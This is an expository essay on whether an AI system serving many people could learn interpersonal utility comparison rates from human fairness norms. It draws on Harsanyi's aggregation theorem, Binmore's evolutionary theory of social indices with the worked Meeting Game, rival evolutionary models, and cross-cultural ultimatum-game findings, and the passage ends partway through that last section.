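# Could an AI serving many people learn its rates for comparing them from human fairness norms?

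## Why an AI serving many people needs a rate for comparing them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts for many people usually pursues a shared objective, a single measure of success for the whole group. Examples include software that ranks patients for transplants and a chatbot that a company tunes to the ratings of thousands of users. Because people want different things, whoever builds the objective has to decide how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. This exchange rate between people is the comparison rate, and economists call the problem the interpersonal comparison of utility. Ken Binmore, a British economist and game theorist, argues that human societies already have such rates, which cultural evolution sets and people apply when they judge whether a division is fair. If Binmore is right, an AI might learn its rates from human fairness norms instead of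 taking them from an engineer.

People often make these comparisons in ordinary life. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Remarks on interpersonal utility theory* (1974), describes two children who must share one can of soup for lunch. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive, while Eve mildly prefers tomato soup and is indifferent to chowder. They open the chowder. The children can see without a theory that Adam's preference is stronger, but an AI needs a number for how much stronger it is, and that number is hard to get from anything Adam or Eve does alone.

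### What one person's choices reveal

Utility is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers outcomes. Choices between sure things reveal only the order of a person's preferences, such as that Ann prefers plan A to plan B, and B to C. Choices between gambles also give a clear behavioural meaning to the size of differences in one person's utility. If Ann is indifferent between getting B for certain and tossing a coin for A or C, then B lies halfway between the other two on her scale. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) gives the general rule that a person's step up from B to A is larger than the same person's step up from D to C exactly when that person prefers an even chance of A or D to an even chance of C or B.

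The zero and the size of the unit on a person's utility scale are arbitrary. Ann's three plans could score 10, 5 and 0, or 50, 41 and 32, and both sets of numbers would predict the same choices, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Replacing a utility u with a·u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, loses no information about the person.

The freedom to choose the unit of a person's preference scale is harmless until an AI adds that person's preferences to someone else's. Suppose that an AI has watched Ann and Ben make thousands of choices and has fitted a scale to each. On those scales Ann prefers plan A to plan B by 10 units, and Ben prefers plan B to plan A by 6, so the sum favours A. If we double every number on Ben's scale, the new scale fits every choice he has made or could make as well as the old one did. But his preference for B now measures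 12, so the sum favours B.

Plan B wins once one of Ben's original units counts for more than 1⅔ of Ann's. Watching Ben more closely will not reveal how his units compare with Ann's, because each person's choices give evidence only about their own scale. Moving the zero of either scale does not change which plan wins, because the comparison depends only on differences in utility between the plans. Harsanyi likewise says that adding utilities requires comparable differences, whereas a rule that favours the worst-off person requires comparable levels, to identify that person.

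An AI serving many people cannot avoid the problem by refusing to compare them, as the theorems surveyed in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) show. Suppose a ranking of outcomes depends only on people's utilities, counts a gain for everybody as an improvement, does not jump when utilities change slightly, and stays the same however each person's utility is separately rescaled. Such a ranking must be a dictatorship, which follows one person's utility and ignores everyone else's. If the ranking must also treat people alike, no ranking meets all the conditions. Kenneth Arrow had proved a result of this kind for utilities that carry only an order, and Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that it still holds when utilities measure differences within each person. Measuring each person's utility better therefore does not remove the AI's need to compare people.

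### Harsanyi's theorem and the weights it does not supply

The best-known argument for adding utilities in the first place is also Harsanyi's, from 1955. It starts from three conditions. Each person's preferences among gambles obey the axioms of expected utility, the standard consistency requirements for choice under risk. The social ranking of gambles obeys them too. And whenever every individual is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent as well, which is a weak form of the Pareto principle. It follows that the social ranking must be a weighted sum:

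W = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ (plus a constant that affects nothing)

By the Pareto condition, two gambles that give every person the same expected utility must have the same social value, so social value can depend only on individual expected utilities. Because social value and each person's expected utility are both linear in probabilities, social value must be a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities. A stronger Pareto condition, on which society prefers whatever somebody prefers and nobody opposes, allows every weight to be positive.

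The theorem does not supply the values of the weights. Doubling Ben's utility numbers and halving his weight leaves the social ranking unchanged, so a weight means nothing until someone has fixed the unit it multiplies. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, held that whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgments depends on how much factual information is available about the individuals.

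The gap matters for how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they tune a model to people's ratings. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify doing this with a reward that adds up users' utilities. It includes the condition that the social ranking treat users symmetrically, which gives every user's utility the same weight. But equal weights select plan A on Ben's old scale and plan B on his new one, so symmetry can settle the choice only after somebody has put the users on a common scale.

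### Empathetic preferences

Harsanyi's own route to a common scale uses empathetic preferences, which he called extended preferences. An empathetic preference compares being one person in one situation with being another person in another, each with that person's own tastes, whereas an ordinary preference compares only outcomes. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, gives the example of an observer, Raj, who imagines having Phil's circumstances and tastes, then Jim's, and decides which combination he would rather have.

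A consistent set of such preferences yields a comparison rate, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Let the observer's choices among gambles over whole lives obey the expected-utility axioms, so that a utility function V represents them. Let the observer also defer to each person's tastes, choosing as Ann would whenever a gamble concerns only being Ann, and as Ben would whenever it concerns only being Ben. Then V must be a rescaled copy of each person's own utility:

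V(being Ann in x) = a·u(Ann, x) + b
V(being Ben in x) = c·u(Ben, x) + d

One unit of Ben's utility therefore counts as c/a units of Ann's. We can find that ratio by offering the observer an even chance of being Ann or Ben and asking whether they prefer plan A or plan B. Switching from B to A adds 10a to the value of being Ann and subtracts 6c from the value of being Ben. If the observer is indifferent, 10a = 6c, so the rate is 1⅔, the tipping point found earlier. If the observer prefers plan B, the rate is higher, and further gambles would narrow it down.

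All this gives only one observer's rate. Harsanyi also needed all observers to share the same empathetic preferences. He expected them to agree because he thought a single set of psychological laws connects people's circumstances and characteristics with their satisfactions. He conceded that we know those laws poorly and will make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but he thought a mistaken comparison was still meaningful. Philippe Mongin points out, for one variant of the argument, that if observers' empathetic preferences differ, each observer ends up with a different additive formula.

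Other critics object to the exercise itself. Adler argues that an observer cannot imagine having some attributes, since someone born in 1980 could not have been born in the first century BC and still be the same person. He also objects that an observer can hold an empathetic preference for the wrong reason. A strictly impartial observer might not care whether she is the person with $20,000 or the person with $100,000 in the same society, although the second is plainly better off if both want money. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, argues that Harsanyi's ratios for converting everyone's utility into one unit produce a uniform scale but don't capture how intensely anyone wants anything. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, rejects the attempt to derive comparisons of well-being from empathetic preferences.

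These are serious objections to the claim that empathetic preferences reveal who is really better off. They are weaker against using the preferences only as a record of the rate a group actually applies when deciding what is fair, which is the use that matters for an AI learning from norms. That use still requires the group's members to agree, at least roughly, and whether they do has to be tested empirically.

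### Three rules for two people

To choose an outcome, an AI needs a rule as well as a comparison rate. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, sets out three rules for a society of two, Adam and Eve. Their utilities are xA and xE under a proposed agreement, and sA and sE under the status quo, the outcome if they reach no agreement. Each person also has a positive social index, wA or wE, which divides that person's utility or gain before any comparison. Only the ratio of the indices matters.

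The weighted utilitarian rule selects the feasible agreement that maximises

xA/wA + xE/wE

The proportional rule, which Binmore calls the egalitarian solution, selects the best feasible agreement at which

(xA − sA)/wA = (xE − sE)/wE

The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of the gains:

(xA − sA) × (xE − sE)

To illustrate the differences, suppose the status quo gives both people zero, every agreement with xA² + xE² ≤ 100 is feasible, and wA = 1 and wE = 2.

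| Rule | Adam's gain | Eve's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted utilitarian | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Proportional | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| Nash bargaining | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Eve's larger index counts against her under the utilitarian rule, because it shrinks her contribution to the sum, but it counts in her favour under the proportional rule, because it entitles her to a larger share. An AI that learns rates from a community therefore also has to learn the rule that goes with them, since putting the right indices into the wrong rule would make it favour exactly the people whom the community's norm disfavours.

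The Nash solution doesn't use an index to compare people. If we double Eve's utilities, every product of her gain and Adam's also doubles, so the same agreement still has the highest product. The solution escapes the impossibility theorems because it uses an extra fact, the status quo. It depends heavily on that fact, and improving Adam's fallback position moves the solution in his favor. Binmore therefore treats it as a prediction of what rational people would agree to face to face, with whatever bargaining power they have, and applies the idea of fairness only to the other two rules.

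### Fixing the unit by formula

The main alternative to learning the rates is to set each person's unit by a formal rule. The most common rule scales each person's utilities so that their least preferred outcome gets 0 and their most preferred gets 1. This rule needs no information about norms and looks even-handed, but it makes the rate depend on which options are on the list. Suppose Ann's utilities span 40 units across the available plans and Ben's span 12. Ann's 10-unit gain from plan A becomes 0.25, Ben's 6-unit gain from plan B becomes 0.5, and plan B wins. Now add a plan that Ben detests and nobody proposes to adopt, which widens his span to 60. His 6-unit gain shrinks to 0.1 and plan A wins, though neither person has changed their mind about A or B.

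Designers have other formulas to choose from. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder's preferences as a list of weights on features of an outcome, scales every list to the same geometric length, and averages them. The paper acknowledges that averaging requires a common normalisation, and that each person's weights could instead be made to add up to 1. This choice affects some stakeholders more than others. A stakeholder who cares about only one feature gets a weight of 1 on it under either convention. One who cares equally about two features gets about 0.71 on each under the first convention and 0.5 under the second, losing nearly 30 per cent of their influence on the average. For two people, *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) proposes building both utility scales from one shared measure, which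 rules out cases where a set of outcomes takes up 0.2 of one person's scale and 0.4 of the other's.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, show what many of these methods have in common. They begin with the familiar case in which one more unit of some good always raises anyone's utility by one, so the good provides a common unit. They then replace the good with any well-behaved way of shifting outcomes, even one that involves no physical good. A set of utilities counts as comparable if one such shift, applied in the amount t, raises every person's utility by exactly t. Given comparable utilities, a planner who accepts Arrow's other conditions, treats people alike and uses only the comparisons that the common unit supports must maximise the unweighted sum of everyone's utilities.

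For gambles over a fixed set of prizes, different choices of shift produce the standard methods. Moving probability in a fixed direction that everyone likes produces Harsanyi's weighted sum, with weights that depend on the direction. Moving probability from the worst prize to the best produces the 0-to-1 rule. Shrinking or stretching every gamble's distance from the worst prize produces the Nash product, with the worst prize serving as the status quo. Economists have defended these methods with separate sets of axioms for decades, but in this framework the methods differ only in their implicit unit. Caradonna and Raines prove that when preferences are diverse enough, these methods and their blends are the only ones available.

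The choice of scale can reverse a decision. In one example, a planner compares two price reforms that raise the same revenue from three households. Summing the households' losses in a common unit favours the first reform, by 0.65 to 0.88. Summing each household's utility in money terms at fixed reference prices, a common practice in applied economics, favours the second, by 1.31 to 1.55. No common unit can underlie that second sum.

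Where several common units exist, Caradonna and Raines say that further economic or normative considerations must decide between them. They do not claim that comparable numbers measure what people feel. Sometimes no common unit exists, because at some point no change would please everybody. Ann and Ben are in that position if A and B are the only plans, since every shift towards one plan hurts one of them. Choosing a formal rule therefore means choosing a comparison rate, even if nobody calls it one. This weakens the objection that learned rates contain hidden value judgments and formulas do not.

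### Identification, validity and legitimacy

Whether an AI should take its rates from human norms depends on three questions, and a good answer to one doesn't answer the other two.

Fairness judgments may not be enough to identify the rates. They also depend on the rule people follow, the status quo they have in mind and their beliefs about who wants what, so several combinations of these factors and the rate may fit the same judgments.

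A rate that describes how neighbours share food may not apply to hospital beds, and it may change once an AI starts acting on it and people adjust to what the AI does.

Even if an AI could learn the rates, they might not be legitimate. The AI could recover a community's ratio between Ann and Ben perfectly, in a setting where that ratio holds steady, and Ben could still ask why it should govern how the AI treats him.

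## Ken Binmore's account of how culture sets the rates

An AI can learn comparison rates from human fairness norms only if the norms contain such rates, and it can rely on those rates only if somebody understands what makes them change. Binmore's theory addresses both points. He treats fairness as a practical device for settling who gets how much in dealings too small or too frequent to argue over, with the comparison rate as one of its inputs. He developed the theory in two volumes, *Playing Fair* (1994) and *Just Playing* (1998), and condensed it in *Natural Justice* (2005).

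### Many stable ways to share

The theory starts from a result about repeated dealings. Game theorists call a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium when each person's plan is the best reply to the other's, so neither gains by changing plans alone. In Binmore's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who cooperate get 2 each and two who cheat get 1 each, while a lone cheat gets 3 and the victim gets nothing. Cheating is the best reply to anything the other does, so in a single round both cheat and get 1 each. But if the same two people expect to keep meeting and care enough about the future, each can cooperate on the understanding that if one cheats, the other will cheat from then on. Cooperating for 2 each is then also an equilibrium.

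Several game theorists independently generalised this in the early 1950s, and the result is called the folk theorem. It says that two people who are patient and can observe each other's behaviour can sustain any outcome they both prefer to the status quo. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, gives the example of a honeymoon couple, one of whom prefers boxing and the other ballet. They could go to the boxing every night, go to the ballet every night, or alternate. All three arrangements are stable, and self-interest alone does not determine which one the couple adopts.

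A group can leave the choice to a leader, but Binmore thinks that our foraging ancestors had no leaders and that fairness evolved as another way to choose. The problems he has in mind are small, such as who goes through a door first, how long each person gets to speak, and who takes how much of a dish when there isn't enough for everyone. He compares fairness to the rule about which side of the road to drive on, where the main thing is that everybody expects the same answer. The comparison is imperfect, because drivers are equally happy with either side, whereas every way of sharing a dish suits somebody better than the alternatives.

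### Bargaining without knowing who one will be

Binmore holds that all the fairness norms people actually use share one deep structure, which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what arrangements people would agree to in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance where none of them knows which member of society they will be. He meant this as a test of justice for whole societies. Binmore thinks it appeals to people because it is a stylised version of something they already do every day without noticing.

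Binmore's account of how the original position arose begins with insurance. Two foragers who set out separately don't know which of them will find food, so when they agree how to share, each has to consider both being lucky and being unlucky. Vampire bats insure each other in a similar way. A bat that finds no blood for several nights dies, and bats regurgitate blood for hungry roostmates, including unrelated ones who have helped them before. Binmore argues that an animal that can weigh its own lucky and unlucky futures already has much of the mental equipment that the original position requires. It only has to put another individual in the place of one of its future selves.

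That substitution requires a comparison rate. Within the family, Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology supplies one. It implies that an animal should care about relatives in proportion to their relatedness, so a full cousin's fitness counts one-eighth as much as its own. The rule gives no such rate for strangers, and Binmore guesses that early humans took them in as honorary relatives and that custom had to settle how close a relative each stranger would count as.

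Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, claims only that evolution produces the outcome people would have reached by bargaining behind the veil, so nobody has to conduct the imaginary bargain. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, reviews a related proposal from psychology that people use rules of thumb to approximate what a negotiation would have produced.

Whether the imaginary bargain leads to the weighted utilitarian rule or the proportional rule depends on enforcement. If an outside authority will hold everyone to the deal, each party has an even chance of being Adam or Eve for good. Each then does best to choose the agreement with the highest average payoff in comparable units, which is the weighted utilitarian rule. Without such an authority, as the economist Robert Sugden explains in a comment published with Binmore's lecture, each party may demand a rerun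 of the whole exercise on finding out who they have become. If a deal gives Eve the smaller gain in comparable units, whoever turns out to be Eve has a reason to demand a rerun. The deal that survives gives both roles equal gains in those units, which is the proportional rule. Binmore expects human norms to follow this rule because he doubts that prehistoric bands had sophisticated outside enforcement.

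An AI that assigns transplants or work shifts, and whose assignments are binding, is an outside enforcer. Binmore accepts that a government would have reason to follow the utilitarian rule if we could treat it as an all-powerful and benign enforcer, though he adds that this argument fails once we treat its officials as people with their own interests. A designer might think the argument holds for an AI and give it the utilitarian rule. But if Binmore is right, the indices the AI could learn from human norms evolved for use with the proportional rule.

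### How people acquire their indices

On Binmore's account, people absorb social indices by unconsciously imitating those they admire or respect, rather than by working them out through reflection or learning them from moral philosophers. Since a stranger's index is a convention, it can vary between cultures, between contexts within a culture, and over time.

Harsanyi expected people's comparisons to agree because of common psychological laws, whereas Binmore expects people to compare others in similar ways because they had a similar upbringing. He also allows the parties behind the veil to disagree about the rate, in which case they bargain over it as Nash's theory says rational people would. Bargaining power therefore affects the result, even though the procedure seemed designed to exclude it.

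In *Just Playing*, Binmore argues that social evolution will keep changing people's indices until the proportional rule selects the same outcome as the Nash bargaining solution, which is what he predicts people would agree to in face-to-face bargaining. The ratio of the indices then equals the ratio of the two people's gains at that outcome. Binmore claims only that one can predict this ratio "in principle" and "under ideal conditions".

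### The Meeting Game

Binmore illustrates this prediction with an example. Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten places, but they value the places differently. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. Ślepowroński's *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore* reproduces the payoffs below from *Natural Justice*. The last three columns are calculated from these payoffs.

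| Location | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36 | −4 | 34 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 2 | 34 | 68 |
| 3 | 16 | 34 | 12 | 32 | 384 |
| 4 | 19 | 32 | 15 | 30 | 450 |
| 5 | 22 | 30 | 18 | 28 | 504 |
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 576 |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 36 | 16 | 576 |
| 9 | 44 | 8 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| 10 | 46 | 0 | 42 | −2 | – |

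Both people are better off meeting at any of locations 2 to 9 than not meeting, so by the folk theorem, two people in a long-running relationship could settle on any of these eight. None of the eight is better for both people than any other.

With equal indices, the proportional rule picks location 6, where each gains 24. The utilitarian rule picks location 8, where the payoffs add up to 58. The Nash solution picks location 7, where the product of the gains is highest.

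Suppose that Adam and Eve's society begins with equal indices and the proportional rule. Under its fairness norm, the pair would choose location 6, but under open bargaining they would choose 7. Binmore's theory implies that people's indices will shift until the pair would choose location 7 under the norm too. Since the gains there are 30 and 20, the ratio wA/wE will settle at 1.5.

If we double all of Eve's utilities, the Nash solution still picks location 7, but her gain there becomes 40 and the evolved ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.75. The ratio changes because the evolved index cancels out the analyst's choice of unit, so the figure of 1.5 does not mean that Adam has become one and a half times as worthy as Eve.

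### Copying an index without its rule

An index has opposite effects under the two rules, and the Meeting Game shows how much damage an AI could do by using the wrong rule.

| wA/wE | Proportional rule | Weighted utilitarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Location 6 (Adam 28, Eve 26) | Location 8 (Adam 40, Eve 18) |
| 1.5 | Location 7 (Adam 34, Eve 22) | Tie between locations 3 to 8 |
| 2.25 | Location 8 (Adam 40, Eve 18) | Location 3 (Adam 16, Eve 34) |

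At the evolved ratio of 1.5, both rules allow location 7. They would also agree with other numbers. Near the Nash solution, a small move along the edge of what is feasible raises one person's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. If we divide each person's utility by their gain at the Nash solution, the two changes cancel, and no feasible move can raise the weighted sum, as long as people can mix outcomes by taking turns or tossing coins. In the Meeting Game, locations 3 to 8 lie on a straight line along which Adam gains three units for every two that Eve gives up, so at 1.5 the utilitarian rule ranks all six equally.

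Away from that ratio, the two rules move the outcome in opposite directions. If a community follows the proportional rule with a ratio of 2.25, it sends Adam and Eve to location 8. A designer might estimate that ratio correctly but put it into a weighted utilitarian objective, the standard form for a shared objective. The AI would then send the pair to location 3, and Adam, whom the community's norm favours, would get 16 instead of 40.

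Small estimation errors can also change the choice. An AI using the utilitarian rule picks location 8 if its estimate is 1.45 and location 3 if its estimate is 1.55. The proportional rule is steadier and picks location 7 at both estimates. When no location gives exactly proportional gains, we can apply this rule in an equivalent form that Binmore takes from Rawls, which divides each person's gain by their index and picks the location where the smaller result is largest. The utilitarian choice jumps because the options lie on a straight line, and it would move gradually with a more rounded set. But in this game, the utilitarian rule is most sensitive to error at exactly the ratio towards which Binmore expects indices to evolve.

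The literature on the theory sometimes gets the direction of a social index wrong. Ślepowroński writes that a large index helps its owner under the utilitarian rule and a small one does under the egalitarian rule, the reverse of what Binmore says. This is probably because he describes the indices as multiplying payoffs, whereas Binmore divides by them. Binmore himself inverts the ratio in one formula in *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?* (2001), although he gives it correctly earlier in the paper. A language model that learned about social indices from such texts could easily favour the wrong person.

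### When the options change

Indices can also go out of date. Suppose that location 8 becomes more attractive to Adam, so that it now gives him 52 while Eve still gets 18. The gains there are 48 and 16, and their product is 768, well above the 600 at location 7. The Nash solution moves to location 8, and the ratio that Binmore's theory predicts rises from 1.5 to 3. (If Adam and Eve can also toss a weighted coin between locations, the predicted ratio is 2.25.)

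An AI that had copied the old ratio into a proportional rule would keep sending them to location 7. By the human norm this would be a mistake, and it would grow as people's indices adjusted to the new options. It is less clear that the mistake would be bad. Eve gets 22 under the old ratio and 18 under the new one, and the only justification for her loss is that Adam came to like one of the places more. But keeping the old ratio means Adam forgoes 18 units so that Eve can keep 4. The theory predicts how the norm will change but gives no reason to want an AI to change with it.

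On Binmore's account, an index applies only to a particular time and set of options. An AI that meets people in unfamiliar situations, or changes what is feasible for them, can't assume that an earlier ratio still describes their norm.

### What an evolved index adds to bargaining power

A designer who wanted location 7 in the original game could have found it by multiplying the parties' gains, without using a comparison rate or studying fairness norms. If indices evolve as Binmore says, the same is true wherever they have finished evolving, because the norm then gives the parties what their bargaining power would have secured anyway. Learning the indices from behaviour would be an indirect way of measuring that power.

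Indices can still carry other information while they are evolving. In the society that began with equal indices, the norm gave Eve 26, whereas bargaining would have given her 22. An AI that learned the norm early would have preserved that difference. The same index may also have to cover a family of similar problems. No single ratio can match the Nash solution in both the original Meeting Game and the altered one, so a norm may depart from the bargaining outcome in a particular case. A bargaining calculation could supply everything in a learned index except these departures. On Binmore's theory, they come from older circumstances or from similar problems, and he does not claim that they reflect anyone's needs or deserts.

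Binmore holds that fairness evolved to balance power, not to replace it, and that a society's standards of comparison reflect its power structure. Ślepowroński points out that this is far from Rawls's view. The people behind Rawls's veil are essentially alike, so giving them unequal payoffs would be arbitrary, whereas very unequal outcomes can count as fair under Binmore's social indices. Ślepowroński concludes that Binmore's theory, even if true, doesn't justify the egalitarian policies he hopes to support with it.

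### The evidence from experiments and foragers

Binmore cites two bodies of evidence, one of them from social psychology. Since the 1960s, experimenters in equity theory have found that people judge a division fair when each person's gain is in proportion to that person's worth, a principle Aristotle had proposed. This principle has the same form as the proportional rule, with worth as the social index. The finding counts against the idea that everyday fairness is utilitarian.

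The support is weaker than it looks, because the psychologists also say that context determines what counts as worth (status, merit, effort or need) and where gains are measured from. This lets the rule fit nearly anything. In the Meeting Game, each of the eight mutually beneficial locations is fair under some ratio of indices, from about 0.06 for location 2 to about 6.7 for location 9. Testing the rule would require estimating the ratio from one problem and using it to predict what the same people call fair in another. Binmore complains that such work has stalled because there is no theory of how worth varies with context, and he offers his own.

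Binmore predicts that fairness norms in all well-established societies respond in the same direction to need, ability, effort and social status, and differ only in how strongly they respond. He expects people everywhere to think it fair for a high-status person to get a smaller share than a low-status one. That fits badly with his example elsewhere of a poor relation at an eighteenth-century dinner table, who was in trouble if he took a generous helping. Perhaps the theory can accommodate both, but an AI would need to know the direction of the effect before it could use the index.

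Binmore's other evidence comes from anthropology. Hunter-gatherers who still lived purely by foraging in the twentieth century, from the Kalahari to Greenland, had no bosses and shared food, especially meat, very equally. Binmore takes the similarity between such distant groups as a sign that the deep structure is innate. He explains the sharing as insurance, quoting the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard's remark that anyone who helps today may need help tomorrow. He also notes that foragers hoard food when they think they can get away with it, and that in some groups people take from anyone who seems to have too much, while the others look on and approve.

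This evidence also has gaps. Binmore reports that Marshall Sahlins, another anthropologist, doubts the insurance story because modern foragers live fairly comfortably. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, notes that Binmore does not consider how hierarchical foraging societies can be in status, as opposed to food. He also finds that Binmore's account leaves unclear why the farming societies that followed held highly unequal ideas of justice for thousands of years. A proportional rule with equal indices would produce equal sharing among foragers, but so would many other mechanisms. Neither the experiments nor the field reports follow an index over time, so the claim that indices move towards the Nash outcome rests on the game theory. For an AI that copies the indices, this claim matters more than the others.

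In his comment on the lecture, Sugden questions whether conventions contain comparison rates at all. He considers two drivers who reach a crossroads from opposite directions, one of whom wants to turn across the other's path. In his experience, whoever arrives first goes first. Drivers follow this rule because they expect others to, and they resent people who break it, but nobody has compared anyone's utility. The rule probably spread because it is easy to learn and applies to many situations. Binmore replies that fairness norms are a special case, and that Rawls and Harsanyi had identified something real about how these norms work. If Sugden is right about even some conventions, an AI could still fit social indices to them, because some ratio fits almost any division, but those indices would not describe comparisons that anyone makes.

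### Would close monitoring make a sense of justice useless?

Paul Seabright, an economist who shares Binmore's evolutionary approach, raises a dilemma about the theory's foundations. The folk theorem requires people to watch each other closely enough to catch and punish cheats, especially if, as Binmore assumes, they care about little beyond themselves and their kin. If our ancestors did watch each other that closely, they could have settled who got what by bargaining, and anyone with a taste for justice would have lost out to rivals who pursued their own interests. If they were often out of each other's sight, a sense of justice might have helped them coordinate when they could not bargain, but determined cheats would have undermined many of the arrangements they coordinated on.

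Seabright thinks the second situation is closer to the truth. A forager who found honey alone in the forest could eat some and hide the rest. He proposes that humans evolved a real disposition to return kindness for kindness and to punish cheating, even when this leaves them worse off. Only some people need this disposition, because the others then gain by acting as if they had it.

Binmore replies that the sense of fairness arose before our ancestors were fully human, and certainly before their language was good enough for negotiation, so they needed another way to coordinate. Today, he says, people mostly use fairness where negotiating is impossible or not worth the trouble. He also replies that monitoring takes almost no effort in a small community, and recalls that his neighbours in a village enjoyed keeping track of his comings and goings.

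The point about language is a good answer to the charge that a sense of justice would have been useless. It is a weaker answer to the other half of the dilemma, because the hidden honey is a problem whether or not people can talk. The two men are closer on that question than their tone suggests. In the same reply, Binmore models a labour market in which each player has a one-in-eight chance of being an automatic reciprocator, and shows that this is enough for self-interested employers and workers to cooperate until the last few rounds.

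If Seabright is right that people care about reciprocity for its own sake, there is less reason to expect their norms to drift all the way to the bargaining outcome, and an index that an AI learned from them might reflect more than the balance of power. Seabright also doubts that a society has one settled set of rules to discover. People argue about the rules while enforcing them, and those who can frame their case in the language of justice have an advantage. An AI that reported a single ratio for such a society would be taking a side in that argument.

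### Partners who can leave

*Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, by Debove, Baumard and André, offers a different account of how fairness could evolve among people of unequal strength. In their simulations, pairs of individuals meet at random and one proposes how to divide a benefit. When a strong individual meets a weak one, the strong one always makes the proposal. The weak one can accept, or refuse and go back to looking for a partner. Individuals who accumulate more leave more offspring, who inherit their habits of offering and accepting but not their strength. At the start, strong individuals offer the weak nothing.

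When finding a new partner is quick compared with how long partnerships last, the offers that strong individuals make to weak ones rise over the generations to about half. This happens even when only 5 per cent of the population is weak, and nearly equal divisions appear in populations as small as 50. Offers rise because a weak individual can refuse a bad one and wait for another weak individual, with whom it will get half on average, so a strong individual has to match that. When new partners are slow to find, offers stay very low.

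In *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, a later paper by Debove, Baumard and André (2017), individuals differ in how much they produce. If one contributes 2 units and the other 1, the high producer ends up with two-thirds of the total. Two high producers working together would make 4 units and average 2 each, so a low producer has to offer a high producer 2 of their 3 units to be worth choosing. In his 1977 work on proportional bargaining, the mathematician Ehud Kalai had said that finding what the proportions should be was the harder problem. Debove and colleagues answer that people's other opportunities set the proportions.

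This is a rival to Binmore's explanation of the indices, but it conflicts with his theory less than it first appears to. The Nash solution measures gains from a status quo, which can include a person's other opportunities. If Eve could get 12 from somebody else, instead of the 2 she gets when the original meeting fails, the Nash solution would move from location 7 to location 6, and her payoff would rise from 22 to 26. Debove and colleagues add an explanation of where such fallback positions come from. In their models a person's power depends on everyone they might deal with, so a calculation for one isolated pair would miss most of it.

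The accounts differ more sharply over what culture contributes. Binmore thinks that the method for judging fairness is innate and that culture supplies the comparison rate. Debove and colleagues suggest that a single evolved procedure, reward in proportion to contribution, could give different answers because people read situations differently. People may disagree about how much work a task takes, whether a partner is lazy or ill, or whether they are in a business venture or on a camping trip with strangers. Debove and colleagues admit that their models fit cultural evolution as well as genetic evolution. But if they are right about the source of the variation, an AI that inferred different social indices from how two groups divide things might have found different beliefs about who contributed what. It would then need to correct its beliefs without changing the rate.

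The models make strong assumptions. In the 2017 model, everyone knows everyone else's reputation, and the population has no families or camps to limit whom people meet. The most important assumption is that the strong cannot stop the weak from dealing with each other. Debove and colleagues say that equal division could not evolve if the strong had this power, and they speculate that such power may help explain slavery and the inequalities that come with monopoly. Seabright reaches a similar conclusion from Binmore's theory, since a slave, unlike a discontented forager, cannot walk away from the social contract. People who depend on a single AI system for something they need may not be able to walk away either. Norms that developed among people who could choose their partners would then be a poor guide to what bargaining with that system would produce.

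## How fairness judgments differ between societies

Binmore expects people everywhere to judge fairness by the same method and to differ only in the comparison rates that their culture supplies. If he is right, an AI with users in many countries would need many rates and would have to find out where one community's rate stops applying and another's starts. Researchers have run large comparisons of fairness choices across societies using a bargaining game, a decision about other people's pay, and imaginary road accidents. None of these studies was designed to measure a comparison rate, so we have to infer what their results imply about one.

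### Offers in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) offers another (the responder) a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if not, both get nothing. They play once, without knowing who the other is. People seldom play as if they cared only about money. If they did, responders would accept any positive offer, and proposers who expected this would offer as little as possible. According to *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*, proposers in rich Western countries offer about 40 per cent on average, and responders refuse offers below 20 per cent about half the time.

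In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues ran this game and two related ones with 2,148 people in 15 populations, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to wage workers in Accra and Missouri. The stake was a day's local wage. The average ultimatum offer ranged from 25 to 51 per cent of the stake across populations.

Offers were higher where people depended more on markets. The researchers measured this by the share of calories that households bought instead of growing, hunting or fishing, which was zero among the Hadza and 100 per cent in Accra. With age, sex, education and community size held constant, a community where this share was 20 percentage points higher offered about 2 points more. Christians and Muslims offered about 10 points more than people with a local religion or none. Together, the two factors predict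 a gap of about 20 points between a fully self-sufficient society with a local religion and a fully commercial one with a world religion.

These are correlations, and some societies don't fit them. The Au of Papua New Guinea buy only 1 per cent of their calories but made fairly high offers, both in this study and in an earlier round. The statistical model, which includes how much a community trades and what its members believe, accounted for only 14 per cent of the variation in individual ultimatum offers.

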